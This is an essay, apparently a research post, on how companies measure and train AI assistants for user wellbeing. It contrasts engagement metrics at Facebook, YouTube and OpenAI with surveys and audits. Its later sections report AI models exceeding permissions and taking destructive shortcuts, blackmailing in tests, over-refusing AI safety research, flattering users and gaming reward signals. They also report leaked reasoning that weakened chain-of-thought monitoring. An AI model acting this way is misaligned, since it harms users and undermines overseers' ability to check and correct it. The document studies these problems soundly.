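According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. People saw more objectionable content than in the first test, but sessions didn't fall, and the company approved this version. Facebook was therefore using visits as something close to a launch gate. Users' judgments still improved the feed, but only until the improvement began to reduce visits.

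A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. The survey questions were also about the world rather than the user's own life, so the survey measured social harm more than wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that employees nicknamed the vetting process for such proposals "Eat Your Veggies".

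Visits were also a doubtful guide to how much good Facebook did. Allcott (2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their wellbeing rose, and afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. Some of their earlier use may have been habit, which weakens the argument that people return to a product because it is useful.

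### YouTube and satisfaction surveys

Between 2012 and 2016, YouTube aimed to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. Around 2015, according to Partnership on AI, it began adding "user satisfaction" to the measures its recommendations optimize. It also penalized clickbait. Engagement fell at first but recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos, so a two-week A/B test would have made the penalty look like a failure. The recovery is the best evidence in these records that a company can gain from accepting a short-term loss of usage.

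YouTube now uses survey answers to help decide what viewers see. Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the company looks at likes, dislikes and survey responses to understand how people feel about the time they spend. YouTube hasn't said exactly what its satisfaction measures cover or how well they have worked. Because survey answers already shape its recommendations, YouTube can't use the same surveys to check those recommendations independently.

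The survey answers had a weakness even before anyone optimized for them, because people who have chosen to watch something, or to confide in a particular chatbot, tend to answer questions about it favourably. Fortune (2019) points out that fans of YouTube stars give glowing survey responses to videos that advertisers and critics find troubling.

YouTube also uses surveys to find specific faults, which puts less pressure on the surveys than training on them would. Viewers told the company that it recommended the same videos too often, and it then experimented with firm limits on repetition, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. The team could test this remedy without training anything to raise the survey score.

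### Why usage tends to win

These records probably exaggerate how often companies favour usage over wellbeing warnings, because reporters are more likely to hear about a warning that a company ignored than one it quietly acted on. The records are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

Usage figures arrive much sooner than wellbeing figures. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that from early 2023 OpenAI tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, which was controversial inside the company at the time. Suppose half of a product's users come back the next day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 51%, a company needs about 39,000 users on each version, and it can get the result in a day or two without surveying anyone. Detecting a half-point difference on the WHO-5 takes 25,000 survey replies per version. If 5% of users reply,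 the company must invite half a million users of each version, after they have used it for four weeks. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so waiting four weeks for each survey would have taken up nearly half the time between updates.

OpenAI's daily tracking is documented, but the idea that the speed of this data decided the April launch is an inference. A faster wellbeing survey might not have changed the decision, since the testers' warning also arrived in time and did not stop the launch.

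Companies also set goals for things that their teams can change. Facebook gave its product managers the goal of increasing meaningful interactions, and OpenAI gave its staff the goal of raising daily users by a set percentage by a deadline. A product team can raise daily use within weeks, but it can hardly change users' average life satisfaction and would struggle to prove that it had. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of rewarded and unrewarded tasks predicts that staff will then put their effort into usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone's pay at OpenAI depended on daily users, so we can only guess how strongly the goal affected individual decisions.

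A bad audit result may lead a team to work on the score instead of the problem. The launch gate described earlier, which passed 80% of harmless updates and 40% of harmful ones, cut the share of harmful releases from 10% to about 5%. Suppose teams make cosmetic changes to failed updates and resubmit them, for up to three attempts in total, and each new survey gives an update the same chance of passing. The gate then lets through 78% of harmful updates and 99% of harmless ones. About 8% of released updates are harmful, only slightly below the 10% with no gate.

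No record shows a company doing this with a wellbeing survey. Facebook's team did adjust and retest a change until it passed, but the test it had failed measured sessions. OpenAI's large gains on its new emotional-reliance test may reflect real repairs, work aimed at the test, or both, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

Competition is the best-documented pressure, because both of OpenAI's alerts were responses to it. Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million users a week at the time, against 650 million a month for Google's Gemini. The effect of competition on wellbeing is less certain. If many people prefer a flattering assistant, as 55% did in the unlabelled comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, a company that makes its assistant more candid may lose users to a rival that doesn't. But Gemini was catching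 up with ChatGPT partly because it had become a better model, and a company can respond to that by improving its own model.

Lawsuits, by contrast, give companies a strong financial reason to heed warnings about wellbeing. Eight states sued OpenAI after Meta, Facebook's owner, had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But the prospect of paying such sums could also make some companies reluctant to collect warnings. Facebook's surveys and memos became evidence of what the company had known, and the attorneys general have now asked OpenAI for similar records. A company that never measures its users' wellbeing has no bad results to hand over. Nobody has shown that a company dropped a wellbeing measure for this reason, but it is a risk for any audit that a company runs voluntarily while its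 competitors run none.

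## Proposals: training on long-run wellbeing, or dividing the measures

At Facebook and OpenAI, warnings about users' welfare had to compete with measures the companies were already trying to raise. One way to end that competition is to make wellbeing a training goal too. Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of AI assistants offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would turn to it for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions. Coding, summarizing and similar work would stay as they are, because users can judge those results immediately.

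Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, and ratings of single replies would never penalize it. In the proposed mode, the user also picks a role for the assistant: a concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks problems through with the user, and a coach challenges the user. If the assistant disagrees, it has to briefly explain why, and the user can overrule it.

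There is a strong case for training on wellbeing as well as measuring it. If the reward includes approval but not wellbeing, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the assistant will neglect wellbeing. Training might also prevent harm that an audit would find only after users had suffered it. In the simulated shopping experiment, training on ratings given after the outcome cut the share of buyers with regrets from 64% to 23%. By the odds argument made earlier, training on a test is worthwhile if it improves the models enough, even if it ruins the test.

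Anderson and colleagues would ask willing users follow-up questions days or weeks later, and use the answers first for evaluation and then, "where validated, as training signals". In their abstract on the conference website, they go further and ask developers to put long-term measures of regret and progress towards goals into training, without mentioning a trial stage.

### Three signals at three prices

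Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The one that requires the fewest resources scores single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting them to see the other person's side, and sympathizing without endorsing. Researchers would still have to show that replies with these features improve users' lives.

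The second is a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will turn out. Developers can use its predictions to reward each reply without waiting for the outcome. One version of this, potential-based shaping, gives each reply a bonus equal to the change in the prediction:

bonus = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

Suppose the model predicts a WHO-5 wellbeing score of 60 at the start of a conversation. A sensible reply raises the prediction to 62 and receives 2 points, then a flattering reply raises it to 70 and receives 8. Four weeks later the user's actual score is 58. The final step adds the actual score minus the last prediction, which is −12. The total is −2, the difference between the actual score and the first prediction, so raising the prediction through flattery added nothing to the total.

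This protects against a bad predictor but not against a bad survey. If flattery also makes people give more positive survey answers, it is still rewarded for that effect. As Anderson and colleagues point out, shaping helps identify which reply deserves the credit, but developers still have to choose the right goal. The final step also needs a survey answer. If 5% of users answer, a company has to discard 95% of its conversations or treat the last prediction as the outcome, in which case the flattering reply keeps its 8 points.

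The third and most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations and favouring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. How well this works depends heavily on what users are asked afterwards. Suppose one style of conversation raises WHO-5 scores by half a point, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. If a company compares one user of each style, the user of the better style will score higher only 50.7% of the time, because the rest of the users' lives affects their scores far more than the assistant does.

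Asking about a particular decision gives a much clearer signal than a general questionnaire. Suppose we pair buyers who used different assistants and keep the pairs in which only one buyer had regrets. At the regret rates from the shopping experiment, about 86% of those pairs would favour the better assistant. That is a good reason to train on answers about particular decisions, if a company trains on follow-ups at all, and to keep the general questionnaire for the audit.

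### The objections, and one more

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that training on preferences is the right default, and that an assistant with a view on users' long-term good would be preachy. They reply that the default would remain and nobody would have to use the new mode.

Others object that long-term measurement is noisy, biased and a threat to privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that it is difficult and want the follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. Their argument supports collecting follow-ups more than training on them, because the flaws of engagement as a measure don't make follow-ups accurate enough to train on. The people who switch on such a mode and answer its surveys may also be unusually keen to be challenged.

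Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism more fully. Users would choose the role, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to switch the mode off. They concede that labels and default settings can still steer people, and want those audited too.

The last objection is that companies could fix the problem through product design, without changing training. The reply is that design features will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval, and may weaken over time. There is some support for this from April 2025, when OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's instructions but still went back to an older model.

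The most important objection for an audit is that a validated measure may stop being valid once a company trains on it. Validation shows that the measure tracked wellbeing among the assistants people had used until then, but training produces a different assistant, chosen because it scores well. Meta's predicted hearts stopped being a valid measure in this way once the assistant had learned to earn them by saying goodbye.

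*We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an earlier essay in The Gradient that also calls for developers to train models to support wellbeing, raises this worry. It asks whether wellbeing measures can avoid the problems of gross domestic product and engagement, and it advises treating any measure as an approximation of wellbeing, not as wellbeing itself. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell a company how to notice when a measure has gone wrong.

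The proposal by Anderson and colleagues can meet this objection with one addition. When a company starts training on a follow-up question it had used for evaluation, it loses an evaluation measure and needs a replacement. They already want providers to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update and to publish what each mode is optimized for. A provider could do both with a measure it had never trained on.

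### How Anthropic separates audits from training

The fullest published account of such a separation is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), though its audits look for behaviour such as deception or working around restrictions rather than effects on user wellbeing. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released to a limited group of customers. Anthropic worries that a model might learn to pass the audits without behaving any better elsewhere. It recognizes that this can happen even without training on the audits directly, if developers keep adjusting a model and checking it against the same evaluations.

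Anthropic's arrangement resembles the usual division into training, validation and test data:

1. **Test.** Staff audit the model and monitor it during training and in use. They don't train on the results of these checks, or try out repairs against them.
2. **Validation.** When a check reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it. They use this to compare possible repairs.
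3. **Training.** The examples that teach the model to behave differently come from a third source, unlike either of the others.

For subtler problems, staff look for the cause before attempting a fix. For example, when Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance in some existing training data about safe behaviour by AI agents, which made Claude refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They showed that these features affected the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance. They added no examples of safety research, so an improvement on those requests would be evidence that they had found the cause and hadn't just trained the model on that topic.

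This can be slow. Anthropic spent several months working to fix its models' tendency to blackmail in certain test scenarios. It has deliberately left some other behaviour alone, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't done enough work on the causes. It is less strict about simple faults, such as a model refusing too much or too little, and may just add examples of the right behaviour.

When early internal use of Mythos Preview showed the model exceeding its permissions and taking destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized this behavior. Staff designed the tasks to differ from the evaluations and didn't check them against any evaluation while building them. They also gave no reward for finishing a task, since such a reward could have taught the model to hide the misconduct.

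### Where the separation failed

Anthropic also tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. But Anthropic acknowledges in the same account that, because of a technical error, the code that calculates rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error had also affected two earlier models. In April, Anthropic was unsure how much difference it had made.

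Anthropic revised the figures in an August risk report, quoted in thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*. It now put the estimate at 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for its successors Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three Opus models. According to thezvi, these are lower bounds, and Anthropic now believes that the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company also admitted that it had several times thought it had removed almost every source of the leak, and then found more.

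*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error would have been easy to catch. Somebody could have looked at 100 random samples of what the reward code received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of missing the error would have been less than one in 4,000. But if a leak affected only 0.2% of episodes, 100 samples would miss it 82% of the time, and the company would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding it. One commenter doubted that the error had done any harm, since the model's reasoning should be irrelevant to whether it completed an office task. Another replied that a reward model might well penalize a model for writing that it intended to cheat.

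A wellbeing survey could leak into training just as easily. Suppose a company stores survey answers in the same database as thumbs-up clicks, and an engineer trains a new reward model on "all user feedback". The company is now training on the survey, though nobody decided to. The essay suggests an automatic test that would work here too. The company could change only the survey scores in a copy of the data and rebuild the reward model with the same random settings. If any rewards change, the survey isn't being held out of training.

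No developer appears to have said publicly that it treats a wellbeing survey the way Anthropic treats its alignment audits. The method would also be harder to apply to a survey. When an audit catches a model exceeding its permissions, staff have an example to recreate. A fall in average WHO-5 scores doesn't show which conversations caused it, or even that conversations caused it, so staff would have to find the behaviour before they could build a validation set.

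### Testing snapshots until one passes

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 had drawn criticism on this point. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, took the report to describe staff running the same tests on many snapshots of a model, using the results to guide training, and stopping when the model passed enough of them. Because every model released this way is certain to have passed, passing is weak evidence of good behaviour. The model might have learned to handle only the tested cases, or might be the first snapshot to pass by luck.

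Testing many snapshots can make it much more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If a bad snapshot has a 10% chance of passing and a company tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. The real figure would be lower because snapshots of one model resemble each other, though it could rise again if the company also learned from each failure. nostalgebraist also noted that an outside group had tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, but never tested the version that Anthropic released.

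Some of the report's authors replied that this didn't describe their work well. They had relied mostly on searching for new ways to make the model misbehave, which is harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions. They had also left some problems largely alone. They didn't understand why the model resorted to blackmail, so the only specific fix would have been to train on examples much like the test, which they thought was too narrow. One author said that if the team had used a lot of information from one evaluation during training, it gave more weight to other evaluations when deciding whether to release the model.

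They also conceded that searching for misbehaviour only postpones the problem, since a company can keep adjusting a model until its best searchers find nothing. They acknowledged that the separation was not completely strict, because the team had not held back any evaluation until the end. They did not intend the assessment to prove that the model was safe. One of them had felt nervous while helping to write it, and wanted readers to see enough to decide for themselves whether to be nervous too.

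nostalgebraist had asked for evaluations that a company runs only once, on the final model, as a condition of release. A footnote to the criticism points out the difficulty. If the final test says no, the company will presumably try to fix the model and run the test again, and it is then using the test to guide development after all.

### Acting on an audit without training on it

Any held-out measure of wellbeing presents this dilemma. An audit protects users only if people act on it. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance, for example, protected nobody when it had no influence on releases. But acting on an audit starts to turn it into a target. Several partial remedies each address a different part of the problem.

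If an independent group draws the sample, asks the questions and keeps the answers, the people it is judging can't choose a flattering sample or write a flattering report. The group would still need the company's help, because only the company can randomly assign users to different versions of the AI.

A measure run outside the laboratories can still become a target. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by amandango, proposes an independently run public ranking of how AI products affect people's wellbeing. Users would rate each interaction on several questions, such as how it made them feel and whether they got what they wanted, so that the strengths of some questions could make up for the weaknesses of others. The stated aim is to get companies to optimize for the ranking. That might be better than optimizing for clicks, but users would give their ratings right after each conversation, when people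 tend to like flattery. The ranking also couldn't serve as an independent check once companies were optimizing for it.

**Rotating the questions.** A company can't easily train on questions it hasn't seen. An audit group could draw ten questions each time from a much larger private bank, as schools can put fresh audit items inside a familiar test. Changing the questions prevents comparison with earlier years, but this matters less when two randomly assigned groups answer the same questions at the same time. But new wording doesn't remove a general habit of answering cheerfully, so an assistant that has taught people to rate their lives generously will do well on the whole bank.

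**Reporting only a pass or a fail** is a simpler way to limit what the model team can learn from each audit than adding noise to the answers. But it also makes a failure very hard to repair. A team that knows only that its update failed is likely to guess at the cause, and repeated guessing brings back the problem with snapshots. So somebody who doesn't train the model should see the details.

The most useful remedy is to require a diagnosis before any repair, since this changes how the company responds to a fall in the wellbeing score. A team that first has to explain the fall, and show that its explanation is right, is much more likely to fix a real problem than a team that looks for whatever raises the score. Diagnosis is slow, however, as Facebook found, and users may be suffering in the meantime.

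A launch gate gives the audit some force, and a rule written in advance is harder to argue with than a tester's unease. Its weakness is that a company can try again after an update fails, and in the earlier example repeated tries let most harmful updates through. The company could forbid a second attempt until investigators outside the model team had agreed on what caused the failure.

A company can also act on a failed audit by restoring the previous version. This protects users immediately and gives the model team almost nothing to optimize, because nobody has to work out what would have scored better. It also makes diagnosing the fault much less urgent. But it won't help if the old version has the same fault, and it means giving up whatever else the update improved, which is why OpenAI might find it painful.

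### Open evaluations that anyone can train on

In 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees will work independently of the company and build evaluations that any developer can use. Applications closed on 21 September, so it is too early to judge the results.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives applicants sound advice on many of the problems described so far. It asks them to use realistic multi-turn conversations, test for excessive caution as well as harm, involve clinicians, and check any AI grader against human experts. It also warns against using a model to grade itself or related models, and suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simple questions.

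The same guidance asks grantees to avoid contamination (test items leaking into training data) and to release enough code and data for others to reproduce their results. These requests are in tension. Releasing an evaluation lets outsiders find mistakes in it and lets small developers use one they couldn't afford to build, but it also lets any developer train on it, deliberately or not. The guidance doesn't ask grantees to withhold any test items.

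Even well-meaning developers are likely to train on test data by accident. Researchers often put a marker string in published test data so that developers can filter it out. But thezvi describes how Anthropic repeatedly trained on transcripts it had meant to exclude, which came from one of its own experiments. People had copied the files before the markers were added, and the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models.

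Grantees could publish their method, their grader and half of their scenarios, and keep the other half private. If a model did much better on the public half, its developer had probably trained on it. This check would miss a developer that trained on similar scenarios of its own, because its model would improve on both halves. These evaluations grade an assistant's replies and can't show how users' lives went afterwards. They seem best suited to the middle of Anthropic's three layers, as validation sets for comparing repairs.

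### One way to divide the measures

In the running example, a company updates its assistant and sends the WHO-5 to a random sample of users four weeks later. Suppose it has hundreds of millions of users and releases a major update every ten weeks. It could divide its measures like this:

| Use | Measures | Who sees the results | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Correctness, safety, thumbs-up clicks at a low weight, and follow-up answers about particular decisions | The model team | Continuously |
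| Validation | Scripted conversations built from problems found earlier | The model team | Every candidate version |
| Test | The WHO-5, a short loneliness scale and some rotating questions about concrete events | An outside group | Twice a year, with new respondents |
| Check on the test | Blind interviews with 250 users of each version | The outside group | Yearly, and after any big change in tone |

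Users' follow-up answers, about matters such as whether they regret a decision or whether a plan worked, would give the assistant something to learn from besides approval. This meets much of what Anderson and colleagues want. The answers may still share some errors with the WHO-5, and the interviews are partly meant to detect those errors.

For each audit, the company leaves a random group of users on the version from six months earlier. The outside group invites 500,000 users of each version to respond. If 5% answer, it gets 25,000 replies per version. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.18 points. The outside group fails the new version if its users score at least 0.29 points lower on average, a result that a harmless version has a 5% chance of producing. It sets a similar threshold for loneliness.

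Ten audits in five years, each covering two measures, make 20 comparisons. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 64%, as in the earlier example of 20 harmless updates. To reduce this to about 5%, the outside group repeats any failed comparison with new respondents and counts it as a failure only if it fails again. The first survey would detect a true fall of half a point about 88% of the time, and both surveys would detect it about 77% of the time.

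A smaller company would learn much less from this. With 1,600 replies from each group, even the first survey would detect a half-point fall only about one time in six. Small companies may have to rely on scripted tests and interviews, or on larger companies' findings.

Suppose the new version fails twice on loneliness. The company moves everyone back to the old version and tells the model team only that the new one failed on loneliness. Investigators who don't train models then read conversations that people outside the survey had with both versions, without knowing which version is which. They notice that when users wonder whether to accept an invitation, the new version tends to sympathize with their reluctance and offer to keep them company.

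To test this explanation, the investigators change only that behaviour, try the changed model on a random group of users, and ask them how often they went out. If the change makes a difference, the investigators write 100 scripted conversations about invitations, which the model team uses to compare repairs. The training examples cover other situations, perhaps questions at work that a colleague could answer better than the assistant. At the next audit, the outside group surveys new people. If loneliness is no longer higher than with the old version, the repair has probably worked, because nobody trained on the loneliness scale or on conversations about invitations.

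This arrangement leaves some gaps. An update could harm people for months before the next audit, so the company has to use the scripted conversations to decide whether to ship ordinary releases. Comparing each version with an older one can't reveal a harm that both cause. To detect such harms, the company would occasionally need to pay a random group of users to go without the assistant for a few weeks. A survey of this size is also too small to detect rare, severe harms, so classifiers and clinicians would still have to look for them.

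A company is most likely to break the rule that requires returning users to the old version, because it will want to do so when a rival is catching up. Breaking the rule would be harder if the company had published it beforehand and the outside group were free to announce that a version had failed.
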